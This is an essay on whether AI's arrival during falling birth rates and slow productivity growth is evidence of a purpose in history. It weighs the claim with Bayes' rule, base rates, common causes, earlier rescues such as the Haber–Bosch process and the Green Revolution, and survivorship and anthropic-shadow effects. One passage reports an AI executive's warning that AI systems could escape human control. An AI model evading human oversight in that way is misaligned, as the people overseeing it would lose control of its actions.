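# Is the Timing of AI's Arrival Evidence of a Purpose in History?

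## The argument from timing and how to test it

According to the timing argument, artificial intelligence (AI) arrived just when humanity needed it, so history has a purpose or follows a script. The argument resembles the design arguments of natural theology, which treat the close fit between an eye and the light it sees by as a reason to believe in a maker. Here the fit is between when machines became able to do much of people's work and when people ran into trouble that such machines might relieve. The trouble is usually a shrinking and aging population. In many countries women now have too few children to keep numbers steady, and fewer workers will have to support a growing number of old people.

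The fit has two rival explanations. On the purpose hypothesis, AI arrived when it did because of some mind, plan or purposeful tendency in the universe. On the ordinary-causes hypothesis, economics, science and chance explain the date by themselves. People who remark on the timing do not always say which hypothesis they hold, and at least one quotable remark has nothing to do with purpose.

### The argument as people make it

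On 29 January 2026 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the interviewer Lenny Rachitsky that the timing of AI had "worked out miraculously well". The remark comes about 26 minutes into the podcast episode *Marc Andreessen* (2026) and rests on an economic argument. Productivity growth, which economists use to measure how fast technology changes the economy, has been slow in the United States for fifty years. Andreessen puts it at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970 and a third of its pace between 1870 and 1940. Birth rates have also dropped below two children per woman in many countries, including China and the United States, and Andreessen expects immigration to fall too. An economy with fewer workers and no new technology shrinks. AI and robots can supply the missing labour, so they arrive when people need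 them to keep the economy from shrinking.

Nothing in that chain requires a planner, and "miraculously" could give way to "luckily" without loss. But the trailer at the start of the episode cuts the sentence off before the words about the economy, and the show's own page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*, advertises a discussion of why AI is arriving "at the perfect moment". Someone who heard only the clip could take it for a remark about fate. (Whether the demographic facts bear Andreessen out is a separate matter; Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds less scope for automation in farming and health care, where workforces are older, than in younger industries such as finance.)

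An article on the payments-news site PYMNTS makes the same argument in warmer language. The writer says that falling fertility threatened to slow growth in some 70 countries, that technology came to the rescue, and that the "miracle of artificial intelligence happened just in time". But the writer then describes about 75 years of slow, uneven progress, which fits poorly with calling AI a miracle.

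Unlike Andreessen, Malcolm Murray asks why the two trends, fewer people and more capable machines, should coincide at all, and suggests that history heals itself. This suggestion goes beyond economics, because it implies that remedies tend to appear because they are needed. Such a tendency falls under the purpose hypothesis even if no mind directs it.

John Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, offers something closer to a mechanism. Smart argues that over 3.8 billion years life has built networks in layers, each orders of magnitude faster and more complex than the one before: self-replicating chemistry and genes, complex cells, many-celled bodies, nervous systems, human culture and technology, and now AI that improves itself. Smart borrows biology's distinction between evolution, which is unpredictable, and development, the constrained process that turns an embryo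 into an adult, and classes the sequence of layers as development. On this view, AI was due in roughly the way adolescence is due in a child, and Smart expects it to bring humanity back into a sustainable relationship with nature.

This argument is much more about direction than about dates. Smart believes that the same process is under way on Earth-like planets everywhere. Even if that is right, it gives no reason why AI should arrive within a few decades of a fall in human births rather than ten thousand years before or after. Nobody has yet observed a second planet on which to check the sequence.

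Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, gives a careful religious version of the argument. She builds on the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who held that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds are converging into a shared layer of thought around the planet, which he called the noosphere. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio writes that it is "not a trivial matter" that AI emerged in a violent century of war. She has in mind Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to break the German Enigma code and who in 1950 asked whether a machine could think. Delio thinks Turing wanted a machine that would think without bias. In her view, his search for one was an example of what nature always does in a crisis, which is to find new ways for life to go on and improve. She made the point more generally to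 Sara Goudarzi in *The church steps into the AI debate*, describing technology as "what nature does in the face of limits".

*Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Christogenesis, is more explicit in its theology and describes divine grace as the "interior direction" of evolution. This is a purpose hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Delio warns that AI may only divide people while the seas rise unless love and a renewed religion guide its use, and Teilhard thought that evolution could wither as easily as flourish. Delio's belief in a direction comes from Teilhard's theology, not from the date of AI's arrival, and Delio interprets the date in light of that theology. Other Christians interpret it differently. The essay replies to Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, rejects the vision of a human-machine hybrid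 crossing into a new stage of evolution.

Dave Karpf, a critic of Silicon Valley, distrusts all stories of timely rescue. The journalist Ezra Klein had written that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people across most mental work, was close. Karpf doubted this mainly because of the "sheer convenience" of such a machine arriving just as the American government and its alliances were breaking down. He suspected that believers were reasoning from need to arrival, assuming the machine must come soon because nothing else would solve these problems. The timing argument instead reasons from an arrival that people have already seen to a purpose, so Karpf's objection does not directly apply to it. AI has also advanced a great deal since he wrote. But his warning about motive is still relevant. People who badly want a rescue are quick to recognise one, which is a reason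 to check the timing argument's premise before worrying about its conclusion.

A further difficulty with the premise is that these versions disagree about what need AI arrived in time to meet, and even about when it arrived. For Andreessen, the need is labour and the date is the 2020s. For Delio, the need is an answer to mechanised war and the date is around 1950, during the American baby boom, when births were not in short supply. For Smart, the need concerns humanity's relationship with nature, and the threshold came in February 2026, when OpenAI said that one of its models had helped debug its own training. Anyone who can choose the need after seeing the date, or the date after seeing the need, will find a match in most decades.

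### Three claims that people run together

The timing argument mixes three claims. The first is that AI arrived when people needed it. The second is that the present is a decisive period, in which events will shape the long future far more than events at ordinary times do. The strongest version of this claim, the hinge of history hypothesis, holds that we live at the most influential time there will ever be. The third is that the timing of AI is evidence of a purpose.

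A person can hold any of these three views without the others, though they are easy to confuse because all three make the present sound special. Andreessen thinks that AI has come when the economy needs it, and he compares the moment to the fall of the Berlin Wall or the end of the Second World War. Yet he expects change to be more gradual than either utopians or pessimists believe, and his passage on timing contains no claim about purpose. Someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity thinks the period is decisive but would hardly call AI's arrival a rescue.

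The distinction between decisiveness and purpose matters most, because people often treat serious arguments for the first as arguments for the second. An asteroid struck the Earth some 66 million years ago, killed off the dinosaurs other than birds, and opened the way for the mammals from which humans descend. Few days, if any, have been more decisive for us. The asteroid's orbit explains the date of the impact, and the importance of what followed gives no reason to think that anyone aimed it. Likewise, even if AI permanently settles humanity's future, people will have built it when they did because chips had become cheap enough and investors willing enough, unless there is a separate reason to think otherwise.

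History could also have a purpose even if the date of AI's arrival is no evidence of it. For example, someone might believe in providence but think God would have been equally content with AI in 1900 or 2300. That person would have no reason to treat the actual date as a sign of God's purpose.

### Bayes' rule and a tow truck

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh evidence, and we can use it to judge how much a coincidence of dates should change someone's mind. A small example shows how it works.

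A driver's car breaks down on a quiet street. Eight minutes later a tow truck comes round the corner. Did a neighbour see the trouble and ring for it? Before the truck appeared the driver would have thought this unlikely, say at odds of 1 to 20. That is the prior, the probability one gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability one gives it afterwards. In odds form, Bayes' rule connects the two by a single multiplication:

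posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is a ratio of two probabilities:

Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a truck would turn up within ten minutes 60% of the time if a neighbour had called, and 2% of the time if nobody had. The Bayes factor is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 20 by 30 gives posterior odds of 3 to 2, so the driver should now think there is a 60% chance that somebody called.

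If there were a towing depot at the end of the street, trucks would pass so often that the driver would see one within ten minutes 30% of the time even if no one had called. The Bayes factor would fall to 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, and the posterior odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The truck would be just as needed and welcome as before, and only the rate at which trucks pass without being called would have changed.

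That frequency is a base rate, or how often something happens in a class of similar cases. The class is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement, because the rate will differ between trucks on this street, in the whole city and on weekday mornings. The choice is much harder with AI, because the cases similar to "a useful technology appears while a society is in trouble" might be a handful of famous cases where a technology rescued a society, or every invention on record.

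The street also illustrates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people can observe, remember or report only some outcomes. Suppose 1,000 drivers break down there before anyone builds the depot, and no neighbour calls. About 20 of them will see a truck within ten minutes. Only those 20 will have a story to tell, so a visitor who knows the street from its stories alone will think that a truck usually arrives soon after a breakdown.

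### What the rule asks of the timing argument

In these terms, the timing of AI is evidence of a purpose if its Bayes factor is greater than 1. Evidence can meet that standard and still change beliefs very little. With a Bayes factor of 2, a sceptic who gave the purpose hypothesis odds of 1 to 1,000 moves to 1 to 500. A believer who started at 9 to 1 moves to 18 to 1, or from 90% to about 95%, and held nearly all of that confidence before considering AI. The timing can therefore be some evidence of a purpose without being enough to convince someone, which depends on their prior as well as on the strength of the evidence.

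The rule also makes the difference between a decisive period and a purposeful one precise. Suppose someone is certain that this century is decisive. If a decisive century is equally probable under ordinary causes and under a purpose, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds on a purpose don't change. A defender of the timing argument therefore has to explain why a purpose would make such a century more probable, which requires saying something about what the purpose is. Even then, a mind that wanted to spare humanity a shortage of workers might have sent AI, or it might have kept birth rates up.

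The main problem is the denominator, the probability of the evidence if there are only ordinary causes. Nobody specified the need in advance, so the evidence is only that AI arrived during some serious trouble. If there are ten kinds of trouble that a thinking machine might relieve, and each independently has a one in five chance of being acute in a given decade, the chance that at least one is acute is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. The longer the list of needs that would have counted, the weaker the evidence from a match between need and arrival.

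Ordinary causes may also link the particular trends that Andreessen and Murray have in mind. In a working paper discussed in Mint's *The next labor crisis may be too few workers*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that countries and American regions with declining birth rates see increases in patents for labour-saving technology. Their explanation is that firms short of young workers invest in machines. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, similarly expects a coming labour shortage to be a strong incentive to adopt AI. His prediction is about adopting AI rather than inventing it, and a finding about labour-saving patents in general does not show that ageing societies brought AI into being. But if a shortage of workers even sometimes leads firms to develop machines, falling births and capable machines will tend to appear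 together without anyone arranging it.

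## Did AI arrive just in time?

Judging whether AI came in time requires knowing when a problem became serious and when AI became able to help with it. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, but few people outside the field found much direct use for it until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agents that carry out whole programming tasks spread quickly in the first half of 2026. The 2020s are therefore a reasonable date for AI's arrival. The problems are harder to date because falling births, slow productivity growth and climate change began at different times and will be worst at different times.

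### Births and the population peak

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size in the long run without migration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, with more than half of all countries already below 2.1. The world's population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls because so many people are still young. The UN expected it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It gave an 80% chance that the peak would come before 2100, up from about 30% in its 2013 estimate. These were still the UN's figures in July 2026, when *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) gave 2061 as the year the world passes ten billion people.

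The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner. In the abstract of their August 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably below replacement already. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that the world needs 2.20 births per woman to replace itself, because death rates and sex ratios differ between countries. After adjusting for recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, they put actual fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, compared with the UN's 2.23. They admit that a gap of 0.01 is well within measurement error. Their estimates imply a peak of about nine billion people around 2056, nearly three decades before the UN's central date and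 close to its low scenario.

The UN's record gives some reason to side with the critics. Its population projection for 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition, and forecasters who keep revising in one direction probably haven't revised enough. The UN also assumes fertility will recover slightly in many countries where women have fewer than two children, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility falling in 219 of 236 countries and territories, with no sign of levelling off. But many of the women who will be having children in 2056 are not yet born, so neither date is certain.

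On either estimate, AI came decades before the world's population will peak, but the answer varies a lot by country. The economist Noah Smith notes in an essay for Asia Times that Japan's population began shrinking in the 2000s. By 2024, according to the United Nations, the population had peaked in 63 countries and areas, which held 28% of the world's people. The UN expects the working-age share of the population to keep rising until the 2050s in around 100 others. AI came late for Japan but early for Nigeria, where the UN expects the population to still be growing in 2054.

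The UN advises countries with shrinking populations to consider automation, but there is little sign so far that AI has made up for the missing workers. If it had, the effect should show up in productivity.

### Productivity and the climate

Andreessen dates the American slowdown in labour productivity (output per hour of work) to about fifty years ago, and Smith dates a slowdown to the mid-2000s. AI therefore arrived about half a century late by Andreessen's date, or nearly two decades late by Smith's.

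Recent American figures look better. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

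The pickup in productivity began three years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effects on the labour market are small and mixed. Most of the analysis was finished in June 2026, and the field changes quickly, so these findings may be out of date.

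A more hopeful estimate comes from the stock market. Innovation Post's *L'effetto insospettabile* describes a working paper by the economists Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell, Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab. They tested whether companies that spent more of their wage bill on programmers had shares that moved more strongly with an index of AI stocks. They left out companies that sell software or chips, because those companies profit from AI in other ways. They inferred that AI had raised the expected productivity of programmers by 32.6% between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, enough to make the economy permanently 3.61% larger. The spread of coding agents in early 2026 more than doubled the effect.

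The two papers are compatible, because share prices reflect what investors expect and productivity statistics measure what workers have already produced. Investors may well be right. But showing that AI *has* rescued the economy requires evidence from productivity statistics, and so far there is little.

AI arrived late for climate change. People have been burning coal on an industrial scale since the eighteenth century, governments signed a treaty on the problem in 1992, and 2024 was about 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. AI has improved weather forecasts and helps chemists search for better materials. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels set another record in 2025, so any savings from AI have not been enough to reduce the total, and the data centres that run AI use a lot of electricity.

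The needs also conflict. The United Nations says that an earlier and lower population peak should mean less demand for food, housing and infrastructure, and so less pressure on the environment. The fall in births makes AI look timely to an economist, but it is good news to someone worried about the climate, and AI had nothing to do with it.

### How far "in time" can stretch

People have called AI timely despite these mismatches, which suggests that the word rules out very little. Suppose that AI could have arrived in any of the 20 decades between 1900 and 2100, with an equal chance for each. Here are ten decades in which somebody might have said that it came just in time.

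| Decade of arrival | What AI would have come just in time for |
|---|---|
| 1910s | A world war and an influenza pandemic |
| 1930s | Alarm in Europe about falling births |
| 1940s | A second world war |
| 1960s | Fear that population would outrun food |
| 1970s | Oil shocks and the start of slow American productivity growth |
| 2000s | The start of Japan's population decline |
| 2020s | World fertility close to replacement or below it |
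| 2050s | The population peak, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate it |
| 2070s | The UN's date for people over 65 to outnumber children |
| 2080s | The population peak, as the UN estimates it |

Ten of the 20 decades would have counted as "timely", so the probability of a timely arrival by chance is one half. Even a planner who was certain to pick one of those ten would make a timely arrival only twice as probable, a Bayes factor of 2.

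Nobody could have built AI in 1910, but excluding the decades before AI was possible makes almost no difference. If AI was possible only from the 1950s onwards, 15 decades remain, seven of them are on the list, and the chance is 47%.

It would matter more if the list were too generous. Someone who accepts only four of the ten decades gets a 20% chance and a Bayes factor of 5. But nobody chose those four before AI arrived, and anyone who makes a list in the 2020s will include that decade.

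The list also contains opposite problems, too many people and too few. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner recalls a talk by Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine from overpopulation. China limited most couples to one child from 1980 to 2015 and now encourages births. If AI had arrived in 1970, people could have welcomed it as a way to feed a growing population, and in the 2020s they can welcome it as a replacement for people who were never born. The claim that AI arrived just in time is hard to disprove if either problem can support it.

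### One source for the problems and the remedy

Industrial growth led to both AI and the troubles, so their dates are connected, which the calculation has so far left out. Growth paid for the electronics industry, which made chips cheap enough to train large models. It ran on coal, oil and gas, which warm the planet, and it supplied the physics laboratories and heavy engineering that nuclear weapons require. It drew people into cities, schools and paid jobs, where children cost more and bring in less, so families have fewer. Slow productivity growth also depends on it, because an economy can slow down only after it has been growing fast.

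The link to fertility is the most open to dispute of these links. The UN calls the shift to longer lives and smaller families a universal feature of modern development. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) uses records of births and deaths that cover 186 countries and more than 250 years. Among countries whose birth rates began to fall before 1990, average income when the decline began was fairly steady, at roughly $1,800 to $2,900 per person in 2011 prices, whether that was in the 1860s or the 1970s. Countries close to Great Britain, where industrial growth began, tended to start earlier than distant ones. Britain's decline began around 1884, Brazil's around 1956 and Ethiopia's around 1994.

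The same chapter shows the limits of this explanation. Countries that began shifting to small families after 1990 had an average income of only about $1,400, and by the late twentieth century countries were starting this shift at very different incomes. The number of countries that have already started predicts when another will start much better than income alone does, especially if they are neighbours that speak a similar language. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner conclude that small families spread partly because people learn new habits and norms from each other. This weakens the link between a country's own wealth and its births more than it weakens the case for a common cause, because industrial growth also produced much of the travel, trade and broadcasting through which habits spread.

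The latest fall in births is harder to explain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for it, and conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, low fertility and AI have a common cause. Smith suspects phones and social media. That would tie low fertility to AI even more closely, because the internet that kept people from starting families also supplied much of the text used to train language models. But Smith admits that the evidence is mostly correlational, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do not think smartphones alone can explain the decline.

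To see how much difference a common cause makes, suppose first that the fall in births and the arrival of AI were unconnected, and that each was equally likely to come in any of the roughly 1,000 decades since farming began. Whenever the fall in births came, only about five of those decades would be within two decades of it, so the chance of AI arriving that close is about 0.5%.

Now suppose that both had to wait for industrial growth, and that each was then equally likely to come in any of the next 25 decades. That gives 25 × 25 = 625 equally likely pairs of dates. In 119 of them, or 19%, the two events are no more than two decades apart. This makes the overlap about 38 times more probable, regardless of when in the 10,000 years industrial growth began.

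Low fertility also lasts, which makes a match more likely. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no economic force that pushes births back up to replacement. If people would call AI timely whenever it came between two decades before the fall in births and ten decades after it, 267 of the 625 pairs qualify, or 43%. The 25-decade wait is an invented figure, and a longer wait would lower these chances. But any wait much shorter than the whole of history makes the overlap far less surprising than it looks to someone who assumes the two events are independent.

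A common cause can also explain why so many countries face the problem at once. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that declines in birth rates that began between 1870 and 1930 took nearly 90 years on average, while completed declines that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. Countries that start later therefore catch up. Denmark's birth rate began to fall 70 years before Brazil's, but its decline ended only 27 years earlier.

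A shortage of workers gives firms an incentive to automate, but there may be another direct link between population and AI. Smith cites the economist Charles Jones's argument that a shrinking population will produce fewer new ideas because it has fewer researchers. If inventions come from people, a very difficult invention is most likely to come when there are the most people to work on it. In a history where population rises steeply and then declines, that time is near the peak, when people are also beginning to worry about the decline.

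### A rescue still to come, and a new danger

AI came just in time only if it helps, and whether it will is not yet known. In November 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and an enthusiast for AI, was still describing three possible futures. Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?* reports that AI might bring faster growth with nearly full employment, put large numbers of people out of work, or disappoint investors and cause a slump. In a slump, the economy would also lack the productivity gains that people had counted on. For now, according to CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, the rush to build data centres is pushing prices up. Warsh has put Andreessen, who called the timing miraculous, in charge of the task force studying AI's effects on productivity and jobs.

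These are economic risks, and some of the people who build AI fear much worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI as capable of "great good *and* great ill". He joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up the search for cures, and he still expects enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. But he also discusses dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. He calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and has announced that Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions).

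Amodei sells AI, so readers might discount his confidence in its benefits. His warning wasn't obviously against his interests either, since WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the same article cites an outside nonprofit, METR, which tests AI systems and reviewed Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Faster progress brings a remedy for the shortage of workers sooner, but it also leaves less time to make that remedy safe.

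AI is therefore a problem as well as a remedy, but the timing argument includes it only as a remedy. Someone who listed the dangers of the 2020s without knowing the argument would put AI near the top, and would then have to ask what had arrived just in time to deal with it. Amodei's answer is that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He may be right, but it would be odd to treat a danger and its partial remedy, both from the same laboratories, as a sign that someone is looking after us.

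### Does the remedy still need explaining?

A defender of the timing argument can accept that a common cause, industrial growth, explains why AI, low fertility and a warming planet all came in the same era. The defender can still reasonably reply that industrial growth doesn't explain why the era should contain a remedy. The same factories and universities could have given us empty schools, a hot planet and hydrogen bombs without a machine able to do the work of the missing workers. On this view, the favourable outcome is surprising because the shared cause didn't guarantee it.

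The reply is correct that a common cause makes events come together whether they help or harm each other. But the favourable outcome has not happened, so a defender cannot yet rest the argument on it. Productivity statistics show little benefit from AI, emissions data show none, and the people closest to the technology think it could still go very badly.

AI's fit with the need is also less impressive than it sounds. Carollo and colleagues treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. A machine that can do many kinds of mental work would help somewhat with almost any problem, including a shortage of workers, a pandemic or a war. Such a tool suits the problem of the day mostly because it would have suited other problems too, whereas a vaccine that appeared a month before the only virus it works against would be an astonishing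 match. Industrial growth has also produced many tools, including contraceptives, fertilisers and solar panels, and people developed many of them to solve problems they could already see.

It is fair to wonder why thinking machines are possible at all, and why they cost billions of dollars rather than more than the whole world could pay, since both facts remain unexplained. But these facts would be equally true and equally puzzling if AI had come in 1980 or 2090, so they don't support an argument based on its date of arrival.

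If the outcome is good, people's decisions will probably be a large part of the reason. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. A believer may answer that a purpose can work through safety tests and legislation as well as through miracles. Perhaps it can, but tests and legislation could have reduced the risk in whatever decade AI arrived.

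## Earlier rescues and what survivors can observe

Like AI, some earlier remedies appeared while people were expecting disaster. Two twentieth-century rescues from famine look at least as timely as AI, and both are old enough for historians to have traced how the remedy came to coincide with the need.

### Crookes and the nitrogen problem

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world was running short of wheat. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat, up from 371 million in 1871. He reckoned that the last harvest had fallen 403 million bushels short of their needs, and that grain left over from earlier years had hidden most of the gap. He calculated that if every wheat-growing country ploughed up all its remaining suitable land, about 100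 million acres in total, the extra crop would keep up with growing demand only until 1931.

After that, farmers would need more wheat from each acre, which would require nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use it only in compounds such as nitrates and ammonia, which chemists call fixed nitrogen. The only large supply was in a strip of desert in northern Chile. Crookes calculated that raising the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take 12 million tons of Chilean nitrate a year on top of what the world already used. At that rate the deposits would last no more than four years.

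Crookes was also president of the Society for Psychical Research, so he was open to the idea of unseen powers, but he told his audience that "it is the chemist who must come to the rescue." Chemists had been trying for years to fix nitrogen from the air, but their methods cost too much. Crookes thought that electric sparks powered by Niagara Falls could do it for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s.

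A different method prevailed, combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. According to the encyclopedia article *Haber, Fritz*, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald tried this and failed. Walther Nernst publicly criticised Fritz Haber's early results in 1907 and abandoned the process as impracticable. Haber and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol carried on at higher pressures, and in 1909 the chemical company BASF bought the rights. Carl Bosch scaled up the laboratory apparatus for a factory that opened at Oppau, Germany, in 1913, 18 years before Crookes's deadline. An estimated 30% to 50% of people alive today depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen.

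Someone had announced the need, and even its date, before the remedy existed. That makes this a very strong case for a believer in providence, but the announcement also helps to explain the remedy. Several of the best chemists in Europe worked on nitrogen because they knew that farmers would need it, and BASF paid for the factory because it expected to sell the product. When Ekstrand (1920) presented Haber's Nobel Prize, he started his *Award ceremony speech* from the same need, explaining that soil must have additional fertiliser to yield much more. If Haber had given up, as Nernst did, the problem would still have been there for the next chemist.

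Crookes's deadline was wrong. The Spectator compared his warning to the "sensational predictions" about coal that the economist William Stanley Jevons had made in 1865. John Lawes and Henry Gilbert, whose field trials had supplied Crookes with his figures on fertiliser, did not share his alarm. Crookes had thought that Canada was falling short of its promise as a wheat producer, but Canadian farmers expanded their wheat from about four million acres at the turn of the century to about 25 million in 1930. In 1931 the world had a glut of wheat. Synthetic nitrogen became essential to the food supply only later in the century. Its first major use was in the First World War, when a British blockade cut Germany off from Chile and the new factories supplied nitrogen for explosives, so Germany's enemies had little reason to see the timing as providential.

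### The famine forecasts of the 1960s

Fear of famine returned after the Second World War, when death rates fell quickly in poor countries and populations grew faster than ever before. India's harvests failed in 1965 and 1966, and it had to import about ten million tonnes of grain in a single year. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock put India among the countries that food aid could not save. A year later, Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

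In March 1968 William Gaud, the head of the American foreign aid agency, pointed to record harvests in several of the threatened countries and called the change a "Green Revolution". India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Terrible famines still struck Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the 1980s, but nothing on the scale that Ehrlich and the Paddocks had expected.

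The new seeds took more than twenty years to develop, though to newspaper readers they must have seemed to come from nowhere. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working in Mexico since 1944, in a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation ran with the Mexican government to increase harvests. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its ears become so heavy that the plant falls over. Borlaug crossed Mexican wheats with descendants of a short Japanese variety, Norin 10, and bred plants that stayed upright. He visited India in 1963 at the urging of the geneticist M. S. Swaminathan, and in 1966 India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed. In the same year, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released a short rice called IR8. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had set up the institute in 1960 to increase Asia's rice harvests.

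The two rescues are also connected. Short wheat is valuable mainly because it can use large amounts of fertiliser, which Haber and Bosch had made cheap. Synthetic nitrogen also helped feed the growing population that the Paddocks worried about. So the first rescue helped create both the need for the second and the means of meeting it, much as industrial growth produced both low fertility and AI.

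AI fits this pattern less well in one respect. Haber and Borlaug were working on the problems their inventions later relieved, whereas the first AI researchers, in the 1950s, were not trying to make up for low birth rates. Demand for labour-saving machines may explain some of companies' recent spending on AI, but it doesn't explain why the field began. To explain that, a defender of the ordinary-causes hypothesis has to rely on the common origin of AI and low birth rates in industrial growth, and on the many different needs whose relief would have counted as a rescue.

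### Help that came late or never

These two stories are famous because they ended well. In 1845 a mould-like organism that rots potatoes reached Ireland, where millions of people ate little else. About a million people died over the next few years and at least another million left. The census counted 8.2 million people in 1841 and 6.6 million in 1851.

People were working on this problem too. In 1846 Miles Berkeley, a clergyman and an expert on fungi, argued correctly that a living organism was causing the rot, though many authorities blamed the weather. But the French botanist Pierre-Marie-Alexis Millardet didn't publish his recipe for a spray to protect vines from mildew until 1885, and growers soon found that it protected potatoes as well. Its ingredients, copper sulphate, lime and water, were all available in 1845. Even without a spray, the British government could have done far more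 to feed people, and Ireland went on exporting grain during the famine.

The waits in other cases range from centuries to less than nothing.

| Trouble | When it struck | Remedy | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague in Europe | 1347 | Antibiotics, 1940s | About 600 years |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1520 | Vaccination, 1796 | 276 years |
| Potato blight in Ireland | 1845 | Copper spray, 1885 | 40 years |
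| Failed harvests in India | 1965 | Short wheat, 1966–68 | One to three years |
| Crookes's wheat shortage | Expected in 1931 | Haber–Bosch process, 1913 | None (18 years early) |

Five well-known cases are too few to give a base rate, and someone else would choose a different five. But they do cast doubt on Malcolm Murray's suggestion that history heals itself, unless healing can take 600 years. Plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in its first few years. If history tends to supply remedies when people need them, that tendency should have been visible then, if at any time.

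Some societies got no help. Norse farmers lived in Greenland for more than 400 years and disappeared during the fifteenth century. The last written record of them concerns a wedding in 1408. Historians still argue about what went wrong, partly because none of the Greenlanders left an account of it.

### What survivors remember

The silence of the Greenlanders is an extreme selection effect. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face five deadly crises in turn. In each crisis, a remedy has an even chance of turning up in time, and a civilisation that doesn't get one dies out.

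Suppose 1,000 civilisations face five mortal dangers in turn, and each time chance alone rescues about half of those that remain. About 31 survive all five. A historian in one of these, knowing nothing of the others, would find that help had come every time and would naturally conclude that something was looking after their civilisation. The other 969 have no historians left to record the times when help didn't come.

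If our past is like this, we should expect to find a perfect record of rescue from deadly crises, whether or not history has a purpose.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to natural disasters. Scientists estimate how often asteroids strike and giant volcanoes erupt partly by looking for old craters and layers of ash. But nobody could find traces of a recent disaster large enough to have prevented humans from existing. Ćirković and his colleagues call these unobservable pasts an "anthropic shadow" and argue that they lead people to underestimate the worst dangers.

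In the paper's main example, the chance of a vast eruption in any million years is one half, and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like this. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, and people on only 50 of them, about 9%, will find an eruption in their past. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the disaster, and for disasters that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence at all. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already raised the same worry about disasters that could destroy the whole planet, and looked for an estimate that would not depend on the Earth's own survival.

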